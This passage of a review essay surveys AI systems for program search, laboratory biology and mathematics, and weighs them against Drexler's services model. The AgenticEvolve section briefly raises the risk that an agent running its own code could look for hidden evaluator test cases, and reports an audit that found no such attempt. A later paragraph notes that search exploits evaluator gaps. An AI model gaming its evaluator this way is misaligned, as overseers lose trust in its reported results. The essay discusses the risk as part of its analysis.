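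### An agent inside the loop

In the systems described so far, the model writes or edits a program in a single call and can't run anything itself. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces that call with agents that work throughout the search, one for each island. Each agent edits the program, writes and runs experiments on it, and can read any earlier program in the archive. The agent, rather than the scaffold, decides which earlier programs to build on and when to submit a program to the official evaluator.

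One of the tasks was packing items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. The usual rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that can take it. In one run, the agent generated 400 test sequences of its own and measured where Best Fit wastes space. It found that 58% of the waste was in bins left with less than 20 units of room, too little for even the smallest item. It then estimated the expected final waste $U(L)$ of a bin with $L$ units free, and wrote a rule that places an item of size $s$ where

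$$U(L) - U(L - s)$$

is largest, that is, where it does most to reduce expected waste. The agent tuned the rule on its own sequences before submitting anything. Its first submission cut the excess number of bins, relative to a theoretical minimum, from 6.55% to 5.39% on hidden test cases.

Peng and colleagues tested what the experiments contributed by running the same system without the experiment tool. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of their three models, the average excess was 3.4% with experiments and 5.5% without, compared with 5.7% for OpenEvolve. The other two models and a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop, showed the same pattern. Without experiments, the agent showed no statistically significant improvement over OpenEvolve, so the benefit came from letting it investigate, not from its persistence alone. Experiments made the system several times as expensive, but the average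 cost never exceeded $4.50 a run.

Analysing, designing and testing now happen inside one agent's working session, which is a step away from Drexler's pattern of visible stages that hand work to one another. An agent that runs its own code might also look for the hidden test cases, which the models in earlier systems couldn't do because they only wrote text. Peng and colleagues restrict what the agent may access, but don't enforce this with an operating-system-level sandbox. They audited the bin-packing and scheduling runs and found no attempt that had reached the evaluator or its hidden cases.

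Even so, AgenticEvolve is an agent with a tightly bounded task. Someone else supplies the problem description, starting program, evaluator and budget. In its trials on twelve problems of recovering an equation from data, 33 of the 36 agents stopped on their own after 2 to 21 submissions, although they were allowed 333. The task offered no reward for continuing once the equation fitted the data.

The same limits hold across the family, and they make it the closest match to a bounded service among the systems built since 2023. AlphaEvolve's customers have to supply a seed program and a script that scores candidates. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's post quotes Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains as saying that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the mathematical problems and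 advised on how to pose them. Gideoni and colleagues' experiment with the uncertainty inequality suggests that the largest gains also come from how the problem is posed, and no system in this family poses its own problems. People no longer take part in the search itself, but they still set the problem and decide what to do with the results, much as Drexler's fifth claim predicted.

An evaluator measures only what its author thought to measure, and a search that tries thousands of programs will find the gaps. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private test cases and found one problem on which ShinkaEvolve's public score had risen while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. The approach also works only where programs can be scored automatically. Novikov and colleagues say that work requiring experiments by hand is out of AlphaEvolve's reach.

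People keep their role in evolutionary program search more by convention than by necessity. The search requires only a program and a score, and an agent that can write software can also write the evaluator that computes the score. Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a skill that general coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can call. The agent still uses the search as a narrow service, as Drexler imagined.

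## Laboratory science with specialist tools

A simulator can score a scheduling rule for a data centre in minutes, but someone has to grow leukaemia cells and add a drug to find out whether it kills them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that biomedical tests are too slow and expensive for the mass trial and error used in program search. A laboratory system therefore has to discard most of its ideas before anyone tests them. It can do this with specialised models of molecules or by asking a general language model to pick the best ideas.

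Biomedicine was Drexler's example of a field too varied for one generic system to learn. Chemists and biologists also had many good specialised programs before capable language models arrived. So if the strong reading of the services model holds in any field, it should hold in laboratory science.

### The first chemistry agents

Two systems from 2023 established the basic design, in which a general model plans and specialised software or equipment does part of the work. Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist, which connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals, a programming environment and a liquid-handling robot. (Google's later Co-Scientist is a separate system.) When asked to carry out two standard carbon-coupling reactions, Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, wrote the robot's instructions and made both products. Andres Bran and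 colleagues built ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 eighteen chemistry tools, including programs that plan syntheses and predict reactions. ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and a robotic laboratory made them.

Bran's team also gave GPT-4 the same kind of tasks without the tools. Chemists judged ChemCrow's answers more accurate, especially on harder tasks. But when GPT-4 graded the answers, it rated the ones written without tools higher, though they were fluent and often wrong. The tools evidently supplied chemistry that GPT-4 lacked, and GPT-4 was bad at detecting when an answer lacked it. This is a concern for the later systems because most of them use a language model to rank their ideas.

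### How the Virtual Lab designed nanobodies

The Virtual Lab is the clearest example of a general model calling specialised ones. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues, from Stanford University and the nonprofit research centre Biohub, published it in *Nature* in July 2025. A person gives a problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which chooses the other agents. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes the team for this project: an immunologist, a computational biologist, a machine-learning specialist, and a critic to find mistakes. All of them were OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions.

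The researchers asked for molecules that bind to new variants of SARS-CoV-2. Variants such as JN.1 and KP.3 have mutations in the part of the spike protein that attaches to human cells, so several older antibodies no longer work on them. The agents chose nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, because smaller molecules are easier to model. They also decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones. Then they selected three existing programs and wrote the code to connect them. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the work, explains what each program did.

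ESM is a neural network that learned from protein sequences to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. To assess the replacement of amino acid $a$ by $b$ at one position, it can compare how probable each is given the rest of the sequence:

$$E = \log \frac{p(b \mid \text{rest of sequence})}{p(a \mid \text{rest of sequence})}$$

A high value means that the change looks like something evolution would tolerate, so the protein will probably still fold. This calculation contains no information about the virus. For that, the pipeline passed promising mutants to AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of Google DeepMind's structure-prediction network that models several proteins together. It predicted how each nanobody would sit against the viral protein. Rosetta, a long-established program that calculates energies from the positions of atoms, then adjusted the predicted structure and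 estimated how strongly the two would bind. The pipeline combined the three results into one score of the form

$$S = w_1 E + w_2 A - w_3 R$$

where $A$ is AlphaFold-Multimer's confidence in the contact between the proteins, $R$ is Rosetta's binding energy (lower is better), and the $w$ terms are weights. Repeated rounds of mutation and scoring produced 92 candidates within a few days.

Pak's laboratory made the candidates in bacteria and tested them. More than 90% formed soluble proteins, so the mutations rarely ruined the structure. Two showed promising new binding. A version of the nanobody Nb21 with four substitutions gained binding to JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original Wuhan strain. A version of Ty1, also with four substitutions, gained binding to JN.1 and bound the Wuhan strain better than before. Two out of 92 is a useful yield for a few days of computing but a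 low hit rate, and binding is only the first requirement for a treatment. Kim and colleagues note that researchers still need to test whether the molecules neutralise the virus and are safe.

People wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*. That figure understates the human contribution, since agents write a great deal and a short correction can rescue a project. Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, noted that people had fixed errors in file handling and tool use and prompted the system between the ESM, AlphaFold and Rosetta stages. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), Pak says the agents did not know what equipment his laboratory had, so his team had to choose among their suggestions.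 Swanson says the agents were "too agreeable with each other", even though one of them acted as a critic.

There is little evidence on how well a single agent would do if the roles were merged. Biohub reports that several roles did better than one agent alone, and Kim and colleagues write that groups of generic agents debated repetitively and often failed to settle on a strategy. But the preprint did not include a comparison with a single chatbot given the same prompts, which the PREreview reviewers wanted. The reported advantage is also in the quality of the discussions and plans. Finding out whether the roles produced better nanobodies would require laboratory tests of a single agent's designs.

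### Why the agents needed protein models

The same reviewers pointed out that the preprint did not measure how much each specialised tool contributed to the final ranking. Even without that measurement, there is good reason to think GPT-4o could not have done the work of all three tools.

The most important reason is the difference in training data. AlphaFold learned from experimentally determined structures and from families of related protein sequences. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across many species, they are probably in contact, and the network uses these patterns to infer the protein's shape. Very little of this information appears in prose, so a model trained mainly on text has had little chance to learn it.

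Speed matters too. A nanobody has roughly 120 amino acids, and each can change to any of 19 others, so the number of variants with exactly four substitutions is

$$\binom{120}{4} \times 19^4 \approx 10^{12}$$

for each starting molecule. A search that adds one mutation at a time avoids most of these, but it still has about 2,280 single changes to compare at the first step. ESM can score them in bulk, whereas a language model would have to reason about them in words. Rosetta's contribution is numerical accuracy. It sums interactions over thousands of atoms, and ordinary software does that faster and more reliably than a language model.

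Specialised models also have gaps. *In silico discovery of nanobody binders to a G-protein coupled receptor*, which used AlphaFold-Multimer, explains that such models do worse on antibodies and their targets because the two do not evolve together in a way that leaves a usable pattern. This may partly explain why so few of the 92 candidates gained binding. Developers have kept building better specialised models. The review *Nanobodies in biomedicine* lists more than a dozen newer protein-design models and reports relatively high success rates for several that design nanobodies from scratch.

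This part of the record fits Drexler's strong reading well, because separately trained models, each good at one task, provided what the general model lacked. The Virtual Lab's coordinator fits less well, because one general model supplied all the immunology, machine learning and programming knowledge needed to choose nanobodies, pick the tools and connect them. Drexler had expected a further layer of services to do this coordinating.

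### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist looks more like a division of labour than the Virtual Lab does, but it depends less on specialised models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes six "specialized agents" and a supervisor that allocates work to them. The Generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses. The Reflection agent reviews them, the Ranking agent compares them, and the Evolution agent writes new versions of the best ones. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, and the Meta-review agent looks for recurring faults and adds its advice to the other agents' prompts. All seven are Gemini 2.0 with different instructions and tools, and none was trained for its role. The system can call AlphaFold, but the paper gives only one example of this, in protein design.

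The Ranking agent runs a tournament. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and gains or loses points in debates against other hypotheses. On the standard scale, the expected chance that hypothesis $A$ beats hypothesis $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Across 203 research goals, ratings rose the longer the system ran. But Gemini decides who wins each debate, so a higher rating means only that Gemini finds a hypothesis more convincing.

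Human specialists were less impressed. They ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5. In the Elo comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, each working as a single model, came close to Co-Scientist with much less computation.

Gottweis and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Some of the tests used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Several results are AUC values, which give the probability that the reviewing agent scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

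| Part removed | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for Reflection | Novelty score, out of 10, for ideas already published (should be low) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Web search for Reflection | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution agent | Quality of hypotheses, scored automatically | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on a purpose-built set | 0.521 | 0.597 |
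| Meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |

Web search made the clearest difference, because a model can't identify an idea as old without information about the paper it appeared in. Extra rounds of revision and feedback mostly brought modest gains. None of these tests gave a single agent all the instructions and the same computing budget, so they can't separate the value of the roles from the value of more computation. The AUC values are also low in absolute terms. A reviewer that scores 0.65 on questions with known answers is a weak filter for hypotheses whose truth is unknown, so the human experts who chose among the hypotheses mattered more.

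In the main laboratory test, the system searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. Those three already had some supporting evidence, and one, binimetinib, had shown limited efficacy in an earlier trial in patients. The researchers also asked for candidates with no previous evidence for this disease. Experts picked three to test, and one, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was less effective against them than against the control cells. Two of seven drug combinations showed synergy in both cell lines tested.

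In a second test, on liver fibrosis, Co-Scientist proposed three molecular targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In the third, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs, that the elements use the tails of different viruses. This is impressive as a test of reasoning, though knowing the answer makes it much easier to ask the right question.

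Researchers used the same model weights to study cancer drugs, liver disease and bacterial genetics, with a new description of the goal each time. Each run still had a bounded goal, but developers no longer needed a different model for each field. People still described the goals and reviewed the results, as Drexler predicted. In the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour describing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results.

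### Robin analyses its own experiments

Co-Scientist only makes proposals, while Robin, from the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the experimental results and uses them to choose the next candidates. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin's agents differ mainly in their tools. Crow and Falcon both search the literature with the software PaperQA2, but Crow's summaries are short and Falcon's are detailed. Finch writes and runs code to analyse data.

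Given the name of the disease, Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then read about 400 more papers and ranked 30 drugs, and the researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, worked. A single paper in Robin's search had already reported that this drug improved phagocytosis in some human eye cells, so the first round mostly recovered a known effect.

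At Robin's suggestion, the researchers measured gene activity in treated cells and found that a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells had become three times as active. They also tested ten more drugs from a second round of proposals. The best was ripasudil, which works the same way as Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold according to Finch's analysis and 1.75-fold according to a human analysis.

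The drug helps in both analyses, but the estimated size of the effect differs by a factor of four. The analyst has to decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that such choices vary between people and between runs of Finch. Robin can therefore run ten analyses and combine them, which reduces random variation but can't correct an error that all ten share. Finch also still depended heavily on prompts written by specialists.

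*Put the Lab in the Loop*, a summary of the work, describes the human input as naming the disease and running the experiments. But people also turned Robin's outlines into precise protocols, substituted a material they had available for the one the cells were supposed to clear, and told Finch what kind of analysis to do.

### Kosmos and the difficulty of combining results

Kosmos, from the related company Edison Scientific, analyses data and searches the literature but does no laboratory experiments. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average run includes 166 data-analysis sessions and 36 literature searches, which together produce 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers. The paper calls the two agents that do this "general-purpose". The new component, which the paper calls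 a structured world model, is a shared record that Kosmos updates after each cycle and uses to decide what to do next.

Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for those that combined or interpreted results. The last figure is imprecise because the sample is small. Still, it fits Ngo's doubt that separate services could pass an understanding of an idea to one another, since Kosmos does worst where it has to build one conclusion from many agents' work. But interpretation is also harder for people, and nobody has compared Kosmos with a single agent on the same material.

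Mitchener and colleagues' estimates of the time Kosmos saves should be treated with caution. Academic collaborators estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of their work. A separate calculation, which allowed 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, gave 4.1 months. This calculation counts everything Kosmos read or ran, useful or not, and a good scientist would skip much of it.

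The paper describes seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings that Kosmos had not seen during the run. In one of these three, Kosmos analyzed data on brain chemistry in cooled mice and identified the same main pathway as the original researchers, with nearly identical effect sizes. It also tried to rule out another explanation, but the data were insufficient because they recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast cells were making it.

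### Confirmation in 2026

FutureHouse published Robin in *Nature* in May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final version includes tests in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue and are usually a better guide than laboratory cell lines. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), adds a second effective compound, KL001. This evidence is stronger than the preprint's, but it still comes from cells in a dish.

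Outside confirmation has been much weaker than the publicity around these systems. Pak, whose laboratory tested the Virtual Lab's nanobodies, is a senior author of the Virtual Lab paper. The scientists who tested Co-Scientist's ideas on liver fibrosis and bacteria are co-authors too, and FutureHouse's own researchers led the work on Robin. Such collaboration is normal in biology and doesn't make the results wrong, but independent replication would be stronger evidence. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a methods paper, is suitably cautious about Co-Scientist. It credits the system with candidates that received support in cell tests under expert guidance, and warns against calling that a broader discovery.

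On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. Some biologists replied that finding the pattern was routine work. MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* also reports the objection that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, so presenting one system as the discoverer is misleading.

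A better check is to test the system's predictions on data it has not seen. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of OpenScientist, an open-source system that investigates questions set by scientists. OpenScientist built a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood, and the model also worked on a group of patients whose data the researchers had kept hidden. This kind of test has some of the objectivity of an automatic evaluator, but only for questions that existing data can answer.

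Other questions require the system to run experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have connected language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a laboratory robot originally designed for drug discovery. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes a closed loop in which the system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. In all the other systems, people chose the question. This system does part of that job, but only for one organism and the experiments Eve can perform.

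## Mathematics

A computer can quickly and decisively check any mathematical proof written in a formal language, while most laboratory science has no comparable check. Mathematics also offers the clearest comparison between specialised and general models. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with systems it had built for formal proof. In 2025 it used a version of Gemini, its general model, and scored higher.

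The IMO is an annual competition for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, and each problem is worth seven points.

### AlphaProof

The larger of the two 2024 systems, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The user states a theorem and builds the proof by applying tactics, short commands that do things like simplify an expression or split a goal in two. After each tactic, Lean displays the remaining goals. When none remain, a small core program (the kernel) checks the whole proof. Building a proof this way is much like playing a one-player game, so DeepMind adapted AlphaZero, its system for chess and Go.

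*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the training of AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter network. The team trained it first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The network then had to learn by practice, but far too few problems existed in Lean, so the team trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. It produced many versions of each, which gave about 80 million formal problems.

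The translator was unreliable. It correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on the first attempt. Its errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. Lean checked every attempt, and the network learned from the successful ones.

At each point in a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search then follows the tactic $a$ in state $s$ with the highest value of

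$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

The first term is $Q = \gamma^{T-1}$, where $T$ is the estimated number of steps still needed and $\gamma$ is a number below 1, so tactics that seem to shorten the remaining proof score higher. In the second term, $\pi$ is the network's initial rating of the tactic, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has already tried it, and $c$ and $\tau$ adjust the balance between exploring and exploiting. This term shrinks each time the search tries the tactic, so the search eventually tries neglected alternatives. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

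AlphaProof trains further on each of the most difficult problems. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trains on them until it proves the original or runs out of time. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past non-geometry IMO problems with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With this extra training, at 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58.3%.

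A model trained for a single theorem is among the most specialised, and training one closely resembles Drexler's idea of training a new service on demand.

### AlphaGeometry 2

Mathlib did not cover Olympiad-style geometry well, so DeepMind used a separate system for it. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh et al., 2025) describes a language model paired with a symbolic engine. The engine starts from the facts given in a problem and applies fixed rules of deduction until nothing new follows. Many proofs need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention and the engine can't add. The language model suggests one, and the engine runs again with it included.

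The system has its own formal language, with statements such as "these four points lie on a circle". It can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. To create training data, the team had the engine deduce facts from random diagrams, then trace each fact back to the premises and extra points it required. This produced about 300 million theorems with proofs, none of them based on human problems.

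AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems from those 25 years, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist. The engine alone solved 16. OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini, both general models, solved none. Geometry therefore looked like good evidence for the strong reading of the services model in early 2025.

Later work raised doubts about how much of this success came from the specialised language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a symbolic engine with extra points added at random solved 25 of 30 IMO problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had solved with a trained model. The two systems' engines differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the language model's contribution, but it suggests that most of the success came from exact deduction.

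*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept a symbolic engine but replaced the specialized model with a language-model agent, InternGeometry. The agent solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, about 0.004% of the data used for AlphaGeometry 2. Chervonyi and colleagues had already found that AlphaGeometry 2 performed about as well when trained in ordinary language as in a specialized one.

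### The same contest a year apart

In 2024, experts translated the IMO problems into formal language by hand. Some problems, such as finding all functions with a certain property, required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of extra training on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together, the two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

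The 2024 entry is one of the closest to what Drexler described of all the systems built since 2023. Separately trained models did different jobs, and people could inspect everything that passed between them. Google DeepMind had also tested a natural-language system based on Gemini on the same problems and called the results promising.

In 2025, models that wrote proofs in ordinary language replaced the specialized systems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Gemini worked from the official International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that OpenAI's model got the same score and also solved every problem but the last.

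| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Time | Seconds to three days per problem | Within the 4.5-hour sessions | Similar to the students' |
| Form of the problems | Experts' translations into formal languages | Official text | Ordinary language |
| What the developers trained | Separate models for formal proof and geometry | A general model, with extra training on reasoning and proof | A reasoning model, using general-purpose methods |
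| Checker during the work | Lean or the geometry engine | None | None |

Neither general model was an ordinary product at the time. Luong and Lockhart say that Google gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google also gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general advice on IMO problems in the prompt. The model explored several possible solutions in parallel before answering. OpenAI's team said it had preferred general-purpose techniques to a system specialised for mathematics, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Three researchers did the final work in two months. A discussion on the Lean users' forum that included Asher (2025) records that OpenAI's model worked without tools, internet access or Lean, but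 that its computing budget was unclear.

These descriptions come from the companies, and the IMO checked Google's answers but not its system. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the problems changed and the newer models benefited from a year of general progress. Even so, it is hard to explain such a large change by easier problems. Google removed the human translators, the formal languages, the tree search and the separate geometry system, and still achieved a higher score in less time. AlphaProof had used about 180,000 chip-days for translating training problems and for its main practice phase, all for one kind of task. This is strong evidence for Ngo's view that a human-designed division of labour becomes a handicap as models improve.

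### From exam questions to open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a good student can solve them in hours. Research problems are a harder test, partly because an informal proof may contain an error that nobody notices for weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof and judged at least five of them likely to be correct. It had also thought its proof of the second problem was correct, but changed its view after outside analysis. The results were not fully automatic, because OpenAI's staff interacted with the models during the work.

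By August a general model could find a proof in ordinary language and then formalise it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports new results on long-standing problems from an internal version of Astra, at a total cost of about $2,000 in tokens. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. In 2024 experts had to write the formal statements before specialised systems could start. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a product in September, so the model was not reserved for mathematics.

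OpenAI had begun training a stronger internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 open problems and the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by this model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000, and point out that this is too little to pay for the swarms of 10,000 agents used in earlier work.

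The scaffold was just one prompt to one agent, so the model evidently did not need separate services to search the literature, propose lemmas or criticise drafts. OpenAI describes it as an "internal frontier model" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which suggests a general model but doesn't rule out heavy extra training on mathematics. The release included the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts gave.

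Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to find by search than general proofs. OpenAI quickly withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. The model failed to make publishable progress on about nine in ten of the problems it received. A success rate of about one in ten is still very high for research, since each attempt is cheap and many of the problems had been open for decades.

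### The zeta function

The October result that attracted most attention did not come from the standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the non-trivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. Mathematicians had been able to exclude them only from a sliver at the edge of the strip between 0 and 1, and that sliver narrows towards nothing higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\operatorname{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of it, then roughly

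$$|\pi(x) - \operatorname{Li}(x)| \lesssim x^{7/8}$$

The Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent to 1/2. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the full hypothesis.

Leech and colleagues infer from OpenAI's remark about procedure that the October result needed far more than three hours of computing. A person also edited the write-up to make it easier to read. So the simplest scaffold was enough for hundreds of results but may not have been enough for the hardest.

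A search such as AlphaEvolve's can find a better construction, but it can't rule out a stray zero, because the function has infinitely many zeros and no finite number of trials can check them all. Ruling out stray zeros required a general argument, so this is a clear case where a prover can do more than program search, whatever scaffold the prover used.

Some researchers still use elaborate systems. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark's *Import AI 480* quotes the company's description of a "research system" running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. The team then gave the system related problems, and it improved the original result twice. The system is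 a scaffold around a general model, but it isn't clear how much the scaffold contributed.

### What Lean still does

People still use Lean alongside the general models because they need to know which proofs to believe. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a division of labour in which AI explores and makes conjectures, and Lean then verifies the results. Lean's kernel follows fixed rules and is not a learned model, so an argument's persuasiveness does not affect whether it passes. As a further safeguard, AlphaProof's developers ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and checked that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

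The proof of the zeta-function result is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A mathematician who trusts Lean can check those nine lines and skip the rest. However, Lean can also verify a proof of the wrong theorem, and Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. Statements in less developed areas of mathematics may also need long chains of new definitions, which are harder to check than a familiar definition from Mathlib.

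Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results, and human readers have to check the rest. Errors could also spread from one paper to another. One manuscript settles whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Its proof depends on two other results from the same release, which were unconfirmed at the time.

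This arrangement partly supports the weak reading of the services model. The prover has a bounded task, with a stated theorem and a limited budget, and a separate checker receives the proof in a form that anyone can inspect. Drexler wanted boundaries of this kind. But Lean is ordinary software, not one of the many specialised AI systems he expected, and the general model now does the guessing, proving and formalising that DeepMind divided among people and specialised systems in 2024. Models can also find correct proofs without Lean, so separating the prover from the checker seems to help people trust the results more than it helps the model find them.

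How provers reach their proofs has also become harder to follow. AlphaProof searched a tree of Lean states, and a person could see which steps it had tried. For the October results, OpenAI published reasoning summaries in only ten cases. This counts against Drexler's expectation that automated research would keep its familiar visible steps, although a finished proof can be inspected in a way that a research plan or an interpretation of data cannot.

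People still chose the problems, which often came with decades of human work on why they mattered. Hubert and colleagues regard building new theories, and judging what is interesting or beautiful, as a separate and unsolved challenge. Lean can't help with that, since it accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones. Independent mathematicians advising OpenAI have asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and cost behind each result. They warned that private models could create "a two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. If that happens, people will still set the questions, as Drexler predicted, but a growing share of them will work for the companies that own the models.

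## Pipelines that write research papers

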